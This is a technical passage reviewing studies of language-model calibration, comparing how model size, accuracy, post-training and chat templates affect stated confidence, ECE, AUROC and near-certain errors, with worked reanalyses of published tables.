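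The full test contains 900 conversations with 18,390 questions, split between easy and hard versions of three types of problem. The structure of each problem sets its difficulty in advance. In one type, an easy problem has a chain of 5 to 10 linked properties, two or three objects and one or two irrelevant attributes, while a hard one has 10 to 20 properties, four to six objects and two to four irrelevant attributes.

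Larger models were more accurate on average, but not always on the hard problems. On problems with a branching tree of categories, Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B on the easy version (73.2% versus 60.2%) but less accurate on the hard one (36.4% versus 39.7%). Sadhu and colleagues state that the larger Llama did better in all conditions, but their own accuracy figures contradict this. In Google's Gemma 4 family, by contrast, the 12-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the small E4B model by about 49 percentage points on both versions.

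The confidence results are harder to interpret, because the main measure is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, whether or not it chose that answer. On the hard branching problems, this probability fell in five of the nine model configurations as the new fact moved further from the conclusion it affected. Such a fall can reflect either appropriate caution or growing overconfidence. Suppose a model always puts 90% on the answer it chooses and 5% on each of the other two. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the average probability on the correct answer falls from about 82% to 48%. Its confidence in its chosen answers is still 90%, so its overconfidence has risen from zero to 40 percentage points.

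Sadhu and colleagues also compared Brier scores when the new fact was at most two steps from the conclusion and when it was further away. On the hard problems, the score worsened by 0.131 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.100 for the 70B model. In the Gemma family, by contrast, the smaller model, E4B, improved by 0.067 from a very poor 0.715, while the 31-billion-parameter model worsened by 0.157, from about 0.04 to 0.20. The larger Gemma still had by far the better score on distant facts. Since the Brier score also rises when accuracy falls, these scores don't show how much of the deterioration, or of the larger model's advantage, was due to calibration.

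## Chat models of different sizes compared at equal accuracy

A larger chat model may have a lower calibration error because it judges its answers better, or only because more of its answers are right. Comparing models at equal accuracy can distinguish these explanations, and most of the evidence supports the second. Chat models state high confidence at every size, so the calibration error of their stated confidence falls mainly because accuracy rises. Larger models are often better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but much of that advantage disappears when a smaller model is equally accurate. One study that equalized the accuracy of three models found worse calibration in the larger ones, but its choice of questions could explain much of that result.

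### Stated confidence barely moves

Shen's eleven small chat models, which all had a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00, answered the school science questions of ARC-Challenge and the misconception questions of TruthfulQA. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options because the right one always came first in the source version, so a model that always picked the first letter would have scored 100%. The table gives the results for the Qwen2.5 family in percentage points. Accuracy plus ECE equals a model's mean confidence if the model is overconfident throughout, and is otherwise an upper limit on its mean confidence.

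| Parameters | ARC: accuracy | ARC: ECE | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7 | 49.7 | 83.4 | 22.4 | 63.1 | 85.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5 | 21.0 | 87.5 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 84.1 |
| 3 billion | 75.0 | 22.9 | 97.9 | 59.0 | 38.9 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 87.9 | 4.3 | 92.2 | 69.2 | 21.1 | 90.3 |
| 14 billion | 91.8 | 2.3 | 94.1 | 78.5 | 12.9 | 91.4 |

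Every model was 11 to 24 points less accurate on TruthfulQA than on ARC, but the sums for the two tests differed by at most 4 points. The models apparently stated almost the same confidence on both, and the larger ones were no more cautious than the smaller ones.

Qwen2.5 1.5B on ARC and Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA had similar accuracy and nearly the same ECE (0.210 and 0.211). Matching accuracy on a single test requires comparing models from different families. At about 75% accuracy on ARC, the larger model had the lower ECE (0.164 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.229 for Qwen2.5 3B). On TruthfulQA, the larger model had the higher ECE, both at about 42% accuracy (0.541 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.412 for Qwen2.5 1.5B) and at about 68% (0.262 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.211 for Qwen2.5 7B). These differences look more like effects of family than of size.

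The advantage of larger models is clearer in discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, AUROC rose with size from 0.522 to 0.655 on ARC and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. Some of that gain remains at similar accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.581 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.492 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ARC, where it was about as accurate. Still, 0.581 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the pattern isn't universal, since Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of only 0.509 on ARC despite answering 89.2% of the questions correctly.

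Chhikara (2025) reports in *Mind the Confidence Gap* that larger models are better calibrated, especially when the prompt lists answer options. Six models answered the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA twice, once as written and once with the right answer listed among three wrong ones. Adding the options cut ECE from 0.450 to 0.037 for GPT-4o and from about 0.80 to about 0.37 for three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

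These figures are also consistent with confidence being nearly constant. Across the six models and two formats, accuracy ranged from 5% to 73%, but accuracy plus ECE stayed between 77% and 86%. Without answer options, GPT-4o's ECE was 35 points lower than Llama 3.1 8B's, and its accuracy was 30 points higher. More cautious confidence can therefore explain at most about 5 points of GPT-4o's ECE advantage. The comparison also mixes differences in size with differences in developer, and OpenAI has not published the size of its models.

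When answer options were added, Llama 3.1 8B got 67 of the roughly 241 questions it had answered correctly without them wrong (28%), compared with 137 of about 1,520 for GPT-4o (9%). Chhikara nevertheless concludes that larger models are more easily distracted by wrong options, because answers that went from right to wrong made up a larger share of all changed answers for GPT-4o (8.0%) than for Llama 3.1 8B (4.7%). That share is misleading because Llama 3.1 8B had far fewer right answers that could become wrong.

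### The correction temperature

If a model's overconfidence were the same everywhere, a single adjustment could remove it. Temperature scaling is the usual adjustment for a confidence $c$:

$$\hat c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves it away from 50%. Shen chose the $T$ that gave the lowest ECE on 200 questions from each test. For Qwen2.5 7B, $T$ was 0.97 on ARC, the easier test, which turns a stated 90% into 91%. On TruthfulQA, the harder test, $T$ was 8.94, which turns 90% into 56%. Applying the ARC temperature to TruthfulQA would therefore have left the model's overconfidence there almost unchanged.

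The temperatures of 0.97 and 8.94 exaggerate the difference in overconfidence, because the required temperature rises steeply as confidence approaches 100%. A model that is right 69% of the time needs a temperature of 2.7 if it always states 90% confidence, but 5.7 if it always states 99%.

Temperature scaling could not fix some models, because no temperature can move a confidence from above 50% to below it. A model that is right less than half the time but always states more than 50% will stay overconfident. This limit affected eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and test. Platt scaling can cross 50% because it adds a constant inside $\sigma$, and it brought ECE as low as 0.02. Neither method changes the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays the same, and a small model's confidence can be calibrated but still barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

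Shen also set confidence thresholds on ARC to keep the error rate on accepted answers below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested this way exceeded the limit. For Qwen2.5 7B, the threshold accepted 99.8% of the TruthfulQA answers, so the error rate matched the model's overall error rate of 31%. The 14-billion-parameter model came much closer to the limit, at 21%. Its threshold also accepted 99.8% of the answers, so its lower error rate came from making fewer errors rather than from withholding wrong answers.

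### Letter probabilities

Results differ when confidence is measured as the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer letter. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. Across models, accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (0.81) but hardly at all with calibration error (−0.07). The table gives results, averaged over the datasets, for the five model families with a small and a large version.

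| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7 → 40 | 29.4% → 43.8% | 7.8 → 15.1 | 0.525 → 0.593 |
| Llama 2 | 7 → 70 | 40.4% → 58.1% | 32.2 → 32.2 | 0.569 → 0.693 |
| Llama 3.0 | 8 → 70 | 58.5% → 78.4% | 22.5 → 22.4 | 0.713 → 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 → 70 | 62.8% → 80.8% | 12.5 → 9.2 | 0.727 → 0.833 |
| Yi | 6 → 34 | 53.0% → 70.1% | 19.5 → 11.5 | 0.666 → 0.638 |

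Accuracy rose by 14 to 20 points in every family, but calibration error fell by more than 0.1 points in only two of them. An overconfident model's error should fall with each extra point of accuracy if its letter probabilities stay the same, so the probabilities in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.0 families must have risen as well. The two Llama sizes on LifeEval behaved similarly, with confidence rising by more than the chance of success.

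Some of GPT-4o's probabilities must also have been too low. It was right 86.6% of the time, so its calibration error could have been at most 13.4 points if it had been overconfident in every bin. Its actual error was 16.7 points.

Models with similar accuracy differed widely in calibration error, and size didn't predict which did better. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.0 8B were both right about 58% of the time, but the smaller, newer model had a lower calibration error (22.5 points against 32.2) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.713 against 0.693). SOLAR 10.7B and Yi 34B were right 67% and 70% of the time. Yi's calibration error was less than half of SOLAR's, and their AUROCs were 0.638 and 0.597.

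Plaut and colleagues also report AUROC for each dataset, so models within one family can be compared. Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate on ARC, the easiest of the five datasets, as Llama 3.1 70B was on the other four.

| Llama 3.1 model | Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | ARC (school science) | 77.4% | 0.822 |
| 70 billion | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 74.1% | 0.836 |
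| 70 billion | WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 77.8% | 0.758 |
| 70 billion | HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 78.9% | 0.817 |
| 70 billion | MMLU (exam subjects) | 79.8% | 0.841 |

The larger model's average AUROC on these four datasets is 0.813, slightly below the smaller model's 0.822 on ARC. The Llama 3.0 pair is similar, at 0.797 for the larger model and 0.818 for the smaller. The datasets differ in subject and number of options, so this comparison is only suggestive. When the two Llama 3.1 models are compared on the same dataset, the larger always has the higher AUROC, by between 0.06 (MMLU) and 0.18 (WinoGrande). A user with a fixed set of questions therefore benefits from the larger model, including on datasets that are difficult for the smaller one. The benefit seems to come with higher accuracy.

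The source of confidence mattered more than size. Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same accuracy on ARC in both studies (77.4% and 75.8%), but its AUROC was 0.822 with letter probabilities and 0.538 with the confidence it stated in Shen's study. The studies also used different prompts and software settings, but these are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The model's stated confidence left out most of the information about its errors that its letter probabilities contained.

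Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models state their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. They ordered the models in each family by average score on four general capability tests, not by size. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and AUROC tended to rise, but the Llama and GPT families had no trend in either. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. Predictions made before a task may draw on different information from confidence in a finished answer.

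### Why better answers can raise AUROC

Accuracy affects AUROC through lucky guesses, though less directly than it affects ECE. Suppose a model answers some four-option questions correctly with 100% confidence and guesses at random on the rest with 25% confidence. This is perfect self-knowledge, but AUROC stays below 1 because lucky guesses have the same confidence as unlucky ones. If the model guesses on 80% of the questions, its accuracy is 40%, half of its right answers are lucky, and its AUROC is 0.75. If it guesses on 20%, its accuracy is 85% and its AUROC is 0.97. Some of the correlation that Plaut and colleagues found could therefore arise without any difference in self-knowledge.

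Psychologists have a measure intended to remove this advantage. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* recommends it for AI systems, under the name M-ratio:

$$M_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Here $d'$ measures how well a person or model tells two kinds of item apart. Meta-$d'$ is the value of $d'$ that would account for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, if confidence used all the available evidence. A ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ of 1 means that confidence used all of that evidence, and a lower ratio means that it used only some. However, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) acknowledges that recent work disputes that the ratio is fully independent of task performance. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes alternatives that rely less on assumptions about how confidence is distributed.

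Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, applied one of these alternatives to four models answering open-ended questions, where the M-ratio is not well defined. This alternative measures how much information token probability carries about whether an answer is right. The first two versions of the paper reported that more accurate models used their information less efficiently, with a perfect inverse ranking on TriviaQA. But the automatic scorer had judged answers differently depending on their length. Correcting this raised the models' accuracy by 2.7 to 13.3 points and changed their order. The rank correlation between accuracy and efficiency weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions. With four models, a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction occurs by chance a third of the time, so the corrected results provide little support for the original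 finding. Comparisons that adjust for accuracy are evidently sensitive to small errors in measuring it.

### Forcing accuracy to be equal

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, by Hager, Zeng and Andrews, compared Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) on only the MMLU-Pro questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, so each model's accuracy was 54.3%. On these questions, the Brier score rose considerably from 8 to 12 billion parameters and slightly further at 14 billion. On the full test, the larger models had better (lower) scores: 0.423, 0.387 and 0.265, in order of increasing size, when confidence was read after the answer.

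The confidence estimates in this experiment came from probes, not from the models' written answers or letter probabilities. Probes are small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate the chance that its answer is right. Hager and colleagues trained them on 1,000 easy questions to study what happens when hard training questions are unavailable. Each model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly, so its probe's training data contained few errors.

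This training may have put the larger models at a disadvantage. On a separate set of easy science questions, Llama was right 92.9% of the time, Gemma 97.1% and Phi-4 97.9%, so the probes for the larger models probably had even fewer errors to learn from. When Hager and colleagues trained Llama's probe only on questions that Llama had answered correctly, its Brier score on MMLU-Pro was 0.622, much worse than the 0.464 it got when a tenth of the training answers were wrong. They also trained probes on deliberately weakened versions of the models and applied them to the original models. The Brier scores from those probes had no consistent trend with size. The original trend may therefore be due more to the probes than to the models.

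Selecting questions to equalize accuracy creates another problem. On the full test, Phi-4 was right 68.0% of the time and Llama 36.6%. Bringing both to 54.3% mostly removes right answers from Phi-4's results and wrong answers from Llama's. A more accurate model should have higher average confidence, but this filter discards many of the right answers that justified Phi-4's higher confidence. Even if Phi-4 had been perfectly calibrated on the full test, with 68% confidence in every answer, it would look 14 points overconfident on the filtered questions.

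A rough calculation suggests that differences in average confidence could explain the trend, even if the models were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the after-answer probes were overconfident at every level, their mean confidence on the full test was 82% for Llama, 93% for Gemma and 94% for Phi-4. Constant confidence at those levels, with 54.3% accuracy, would give Brier scores of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.41, the same pattern of a large rise followed by a small one. Because each model comes from a different developer, the higher confidence need not be due to size.

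Barkan and colleagues used a similar filter in a second experiment. They kept 271 programming tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and drew from both sets so that each model would succeed half the time. For two models released later, they replaced the tasks that didn't fit this pattern. The models saw nine tasks in a row, could accept or decline each one, and learned the outcome of those they accepted. Every model predicted a success rate above 50% on the first task and still did on the ninth.

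For a strong model, a high prediction on the first task may have been reasonable, because its success rate on the unfiltered tasks was probably above 50%. A high prediction on the ninth task is harder to justify, because by then the model has seen its own failures. Several Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more cautious and earned more in the experiment by declining more tasks. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

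### A design that could settle the question

A decisive study would compare models of different sizes at equal accuracy without using their own answers to choose the questions. It would test at least four or five sizes from one model family, all with the same training data and post-training. The questions would share one subject and one format, preferably open-ended so that lucky guesses are rare. Before the test, the study would sort the questions into perhaps ten difficulty levels, using either unrelated models or counts of how often each fact appears in the training text.

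Each model would answer every question, and the researchers would record its accuracy, mean confidence, signed gap and AUROC in each stratum. They would need to report results for token probability and stated confidence separately. A small model might answer half the questions correctly in the third stratum, while a large model might do so in the seventh. Comparing those two strata would match the models on accuracy while keeping every question in them, including those on which the models disagree. The strata should be large enough to detect small differences in the gap.

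If models of all sizes had the same gap and AUROC at equal accuracy, size would help only by producing more right answers. Smaller gaps in the larger models would suggest that size also improves their confidence estimates. The same data would also allow comparisons within a single stratum, which are more useful for choosing a model for a particular set of hard questions. Shen's Qwen2.5 results come closest to this design, with five sizes from one family, but they cover only two tests, which differ in subject as well as difficulty.

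## The same model before and after post-training

Post-training usually makes a model's calibration worse. It seems to worsen calibration somewhat more on hard questions than on easy ones, and model size hardly changes that difference, but both findings come from one study whose tables contradict each other. After post-training, larger models have lower calibration errors than smaller ones, mostly because they are more accurate.

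Comparing one model before and after post-training has an advantage over comparing different models because the pretraining data and number of parameters stay the same. Any change in calibration must therefore come from post-training or from a change in how researchers prompt the model.

### GPT-4 and an early repair

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested both versions of GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU exam questions and plotted the probability each version assigned to each option (A, B, C or D) against how often that option was right. The pretrained model's points lay close to the diagonal, and the post-trained model's were much further from it. Lower accuracy is unlikely to be the cause, since the model averaged 73.7% on a range of multiple-choice exams before post-training and 74.0% after. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or split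 the questions by difficulty.

Few developers have published such plots since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Later evidence therefore comes mostly from open-weight models, which are often small.

Kadavath and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that their own pretrained models became very poorly calibrated after RLHF. Adjusting the probabilities with a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. The poor calibration did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. They said the experiment was a quick one and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could fix.

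### When one temperature is enough

On a multiple-choice question, temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives 95% to one of four options and splits the rest evenly, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the 95% to 63%. An even split of 25% each doesn't change.

If post-training raised every probability to the power 2.5, a temperature of 2.5 would exactly undo the change. Before that correction, the calibration error would depend on the difficulty of the question. The table shows this for a model that was perfectly calibrated before post-training and whose accuracy doesn't change.

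| Accuracy and confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | +10 points |
| 55% | 90% | +35 points |
| 40% | 65% | +25 points |
| 25% | 25% | 0 |

Post-training harms calibration most on questions of medium difficulty. Confidence that is already near 100% can't rise much, and confidence split evenly among the possible answers stays evenly split. So even if overconfidence rises more on hard questions than on easy ones, that doesn't show that post-training affected the model differently on the two kinds of question.

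A single temperature cannot calibrate a model whose accuracy varies across questions it answers with the same confidence. Suppose a chat model gives 95% confidence on both easy and hard questions, but is right on 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Any temperature changes its confidence by the same amount on both. Lowering it to 65% would leave the model 25 points underconfident on the easy questions and 25 points overconfident on the hard ones.

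Shen's chat models came close to this situation, since they needed very different temperatures on an easier test and a harder one. But Shen tested only chat models, so the results don't show how much of the problem began in post-training.

### A difference of differences

Testing whether post-training does more harm on hard questions takes four measurements of ECE for each model: before and after post-training, on easy and on hard questions. The quantity of interest is the rise on hard questions minus the rise on easy ones:

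$$D=\bigl(\mathrm{ECE}^{\text{hard}}_{\text{after}}-\mathrm{ECE}^{\text{hard}}_{\text{before}}\bigr)-\bigl(\mathrm{ECE}^{\text{easy}}_{\text{after}}-\mathrm{ECE}^{\text{easy}}_{\text{before}}\bigr)$$

A positive $D$ means that post-training added more error on the hard questions than on the easy ones. To see whether size matters, researchers would compare $D$ between a large and a small model from the same family. If $D$ is lower for the large model, greater size reduces the extra error on hard questions.

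A difference in accuracy between easy and hard questions can make $D$ positive by itself. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated before post-training and always 95% confident after it, with an accuracy of 80% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. Post-training adds 0.15 to the ECE on easy questions and 0.65 on hard ones, so $D$ is 0.50, the same as the difference in accuracy. A $D$ close to the accuracy difference means that confidence no longer varies with difficulty, and a much smaller $D$ means that it still does.

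Signed overconfidence, where a study reports it, is the better measure for this comparison, because ECE can stay the same when a model goes from underconfident to overconfident.

### Post-trained models on four datasets

Nakkiran and colleagues tested post-trained models on the same four datasets as the pretrained ones, again using sampled confidence. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

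When reasoning step by step, the pretrained models were underconfident on both GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and OpenMathInstruct, which consists mostly of competition-level problems. After post-training, they were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, which is a clear hard-easy effect. No single temperature could correct both errors, because lowering confidence would improve calibration on OpenMathInstruct but worsen it on GSM8K. About 16% of the OpenMathInstruct problems derive from GSM8K, so the contrast would probably be sharper without the overlap.

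More capable post-trained models were not consistently better calibrated. In overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error, except that higher accuracy lowers the maximum possible error. In underconfident models, the error tended to fall only as accuracy approached 100%, and the researchers were not sure this pattern was robust.

They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not. Because the comparison covers only one model at one size, it can't show whether a larger model would lose less calibration.

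### Near-certain errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their chat versions. The models answered 22,267 factual questions, 9,758 from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of widely varying fame. Confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

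Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. Pretrained models made 38 to 104 of these errors each, and chat models made 560 to 2,061 each, an increase of 10 to 35 times. Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed 98.6% as genuine, so faulty scoring does not explain the increase. In PopQA, the errors were most common on less famous subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

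These multiples overstate the loss of calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets up to 5% of its near-certain answers wrong, so it makes more near-certain errors when it gives more of these answers. The effect is visible in Tülu 3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. The last column in the table can be calculated from the two before it.

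| Stage | Right, with 95%+ confidence | Wrong, with 95%+ confidence | Share of 95%+ answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% of all answers | 0.28% of all answers | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| Preference optimisation | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

After post-training, near-certain errors were more than 13 times as common. Part of the increase came from the model giving near-certain answers four times as often, but those answers were also three times as likely to be wrong. A user who trusts answers above 95% confidence would be wrong about one time in eight, instead of one in 25.

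Every stage made the problem worse. After supervised fine-tuning, the error rate was 8%, not far above the 5% maximum for a calibrated model. This roughly agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues, who found better calibration at that stage.

The Tülu 3 comparison is fairly well controlled because answers stayed about three tokens long. Huang and colleagues also followed a Mistral 7B model through fine-tuning and DPO, but its answers grew from about 3 tokens to roughly 10 after fine-tuning and 30 or 40 after DPO. The fine-tuned model made 13 near-certain errors, compared with 186 for the pretrained model. They attribute the drop to the model answering in full sentences, where ordinary choices of wording lower the average token probability even if the model has high confidence in the fact.

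### Does size change the effect of difficulty?

Huang and colleagues give separate ECEs for PopQA and TriviaQA, so $D$ can be calculated for two sizes of Qwen3. PopQA is the harder of the two datasets. After post-training, the smaller model correctly answered 43.8% of PopQA questions and 61.1% of TriviaQA questions.

| Model | Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | PopQA | 0.041 | 0.268 | 0.227 |
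| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.181 |
| Qwen3 14B | PopQA | 0.038 | 0.251 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3 14B | TriviaQA | 0.029 | 0.198 | 0.169 |

$D$ is 0.227 − 0.181 = 0.046 for the smaller model and 0.213 − 0.169 = 0.044 for the larger one. Post-training therefore did slightly more harm on the harder dataset, and almost doubling the model's size changed $D$ by only 0.002. For Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, $D$ is between 0.040 and 0.060.

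If the chat models had been equally confident on both datasets, $D$ would have been about 0.17 for each Qwen3 model. The actual values are roughly a quarter of that, so the models' confidence still followed much of the change in difficulty.

After post-training, both models' near-certain answers were wrong more often, especially on obscure facts. On TriviaQA, which covers common trivia, the share of these answers that were wrong rose from 1.0% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 1.0% to 5.2% for the larger one. The new rates are close to the 5% error rate expected at 95% confidence. On PopQA, which covers more obscure facts, the share rose from about 1.5% to 11.3% for the smaller model and from 1.6% to 11.9% for the larger. A user could still rely on near-certain answers about common trivia but not about obscure facts, and the larger model was no more reliable than the smaller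 one.

However, the study's tables conflict, so these sums are more useful as an illustration of the method than as an answer. In the summary table, the accuracy of Qwen3 8B falls from 45.9% to 37.9% after post-training, but in the table split by dataset, it rises by about 10 points on both datasets. The model's near-certain errors after post-training number 1,768 in the summary table and 924 in the split table. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the counts are 2,061 and 1,130.

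The ECEs also conflict. The summary gives the chat version of Qwen3 8B a pooled ECE of 0.400. With the same bins, a pooled ECE can't exceed the weighted average of its parts, which here is 0.245, so the two tables must come from different answers or calculations. Even if the tables were consistent, two datasets would be a weak test of the effect of difficulty, because PopQA and TriviaQA also differ in style.

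### Pairs over a wider range of sizes

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested a wider range of sizes, with a small and a large model from each of three families. They ran each model on MMLU before and after post-training and took confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, so the last column shows how close each chat model's ECE came to that limit.

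| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Rise | Error rate after | ECE as share of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 30.9% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.052 | 20.7% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.199 | 27.0% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.098 | 16.8% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.360 | 41.9% | 101% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.143 | 25.5% | 96% |

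In every family, post-training raised the larger model's ECE by at most about half as much as the smaller model's. The larger models had lower ECEs mainly because they made fewer errors, and the last column suggests that size itself did not protect their calibration. Both Llama models reached a little over half of their ceiling, and both Gemma models were almost completely certain of every answer, right or wrong. The differences between families were much greater than those between sizes.

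Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their scores as averages over all four options, but the small Gemma model's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for such an average at 58% accuracy. The scores probably cover only the chosen option, and the comparison with the error rate depends on this. Nearly all the published accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had only 285 questions, or five per subject. With so few questions, differences of a few points in the last column could easily be due to chance, and splitting the questions by difficulty would not give a usable estimate of $D$.

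Other studies cover several sizes or several stages of training, but not both. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that calibration improved with size in pretrained Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It improved even on MMLU, where every size scored barely above chance, so rising accuracy can't have caused the improvement there. But they post-trained only a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so they couldn't test whether larger models are still better calibrated after post-training.

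In that LLaMA model, fine-tuning on example instructions worsened calibration, and RLHF after that did not make it significantly worse. This seems to conflict with the two studies in which preference optimisation made calibration much worse. The results may differ because Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with small adapters, leaving the original weights fixed. They had found that such adapters also limited the harm from fine-tuning.

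*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tests four post-trained models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how calibration varies with model size. The models were chosen because they were badly calibrated, so their calibration may be worse than average.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that post-training significantly worsened many measures of calibration on multiple-choice questions but improved some measures on open-ended questions. Three chat models were much worse calibrated than most of the others, and two of them were very small (Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B).

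### The effect of the chat format

Researchers usually change the prompt when they move from a pretrained model to its chat version. A chat model receives text in a template that labels each part as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that these labels affect confidence. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, either as the model's own reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

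Models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), the probability the model gives to the answer being true, and 18 points for stated percentages. It was 27 points when models chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. The questions and answers were the same in both conditions, so accuracy can't explain the difference. This extra confidence made calibration worse, and presenting the answers as the user's was a simple way to reduce overconfidence.

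Whether larger models were less affected depended on how confidence was measured. With P(True), the difference was smaller for the larger model in all three families. With stated percentages, it was smaller for the larger model in the Llama family (2 points, compared with 8 for the smaller model) but greater in Qwen3 (35 compared with 20) and Gemma 3 (32 compared with 12).

The template may therefore account for some of the increase in calibration error that studies attribute to post-training. Its share was small when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration from letter probabilities on MMLU. With the same plain prompt before and after, post-training raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and adding the template raised it by another 0.027.

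For near-certain errors, the prompt mattered much more. Huang and colleagues gave three chat models a bare question without the chat template. Qwen3 8B made 378 near-certain errors, compared with 924 with the template and 92 for the pretrained model. About a third of the increase over the pretrained model therefore remained without the template. The share was about half for Mistral 7B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights caused most of the increase, but their counts don't support this for Qwen3 or Llama. The bare prompt also lacked the two solved examples that the pretrained models received, so the test doesn't isolate the template's effect.

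### Lost information or a distorted scale

Post-training could damage calibration in two ways. It could make confidence too high but leave answers ranked by how likely they are to be right, in which case a correction fitted on a modest number of labeled answers would repair the calibration. Or it could give right and wrong answers the same confidence, in which case no correction of that confidence could separate them.

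Huang and colleagues found some evidence of lost information. They drew ten new samples for each near-certain error, and for 68% of these errors the model repeated the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models but 0.51 in chat models, which is barely better than guessing.

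The fall to 0.51 may exaggerate the loss. Agreement among samples had a similarly low AUROC (0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen) in a test limited to answers with at least 95% confidence. Such answers rarely vary between samples, so agreement can barely distinguish them. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.661 for Mistral and 0.723 for Qwen on the same answers, so even the difference between 96% and 99.9% helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

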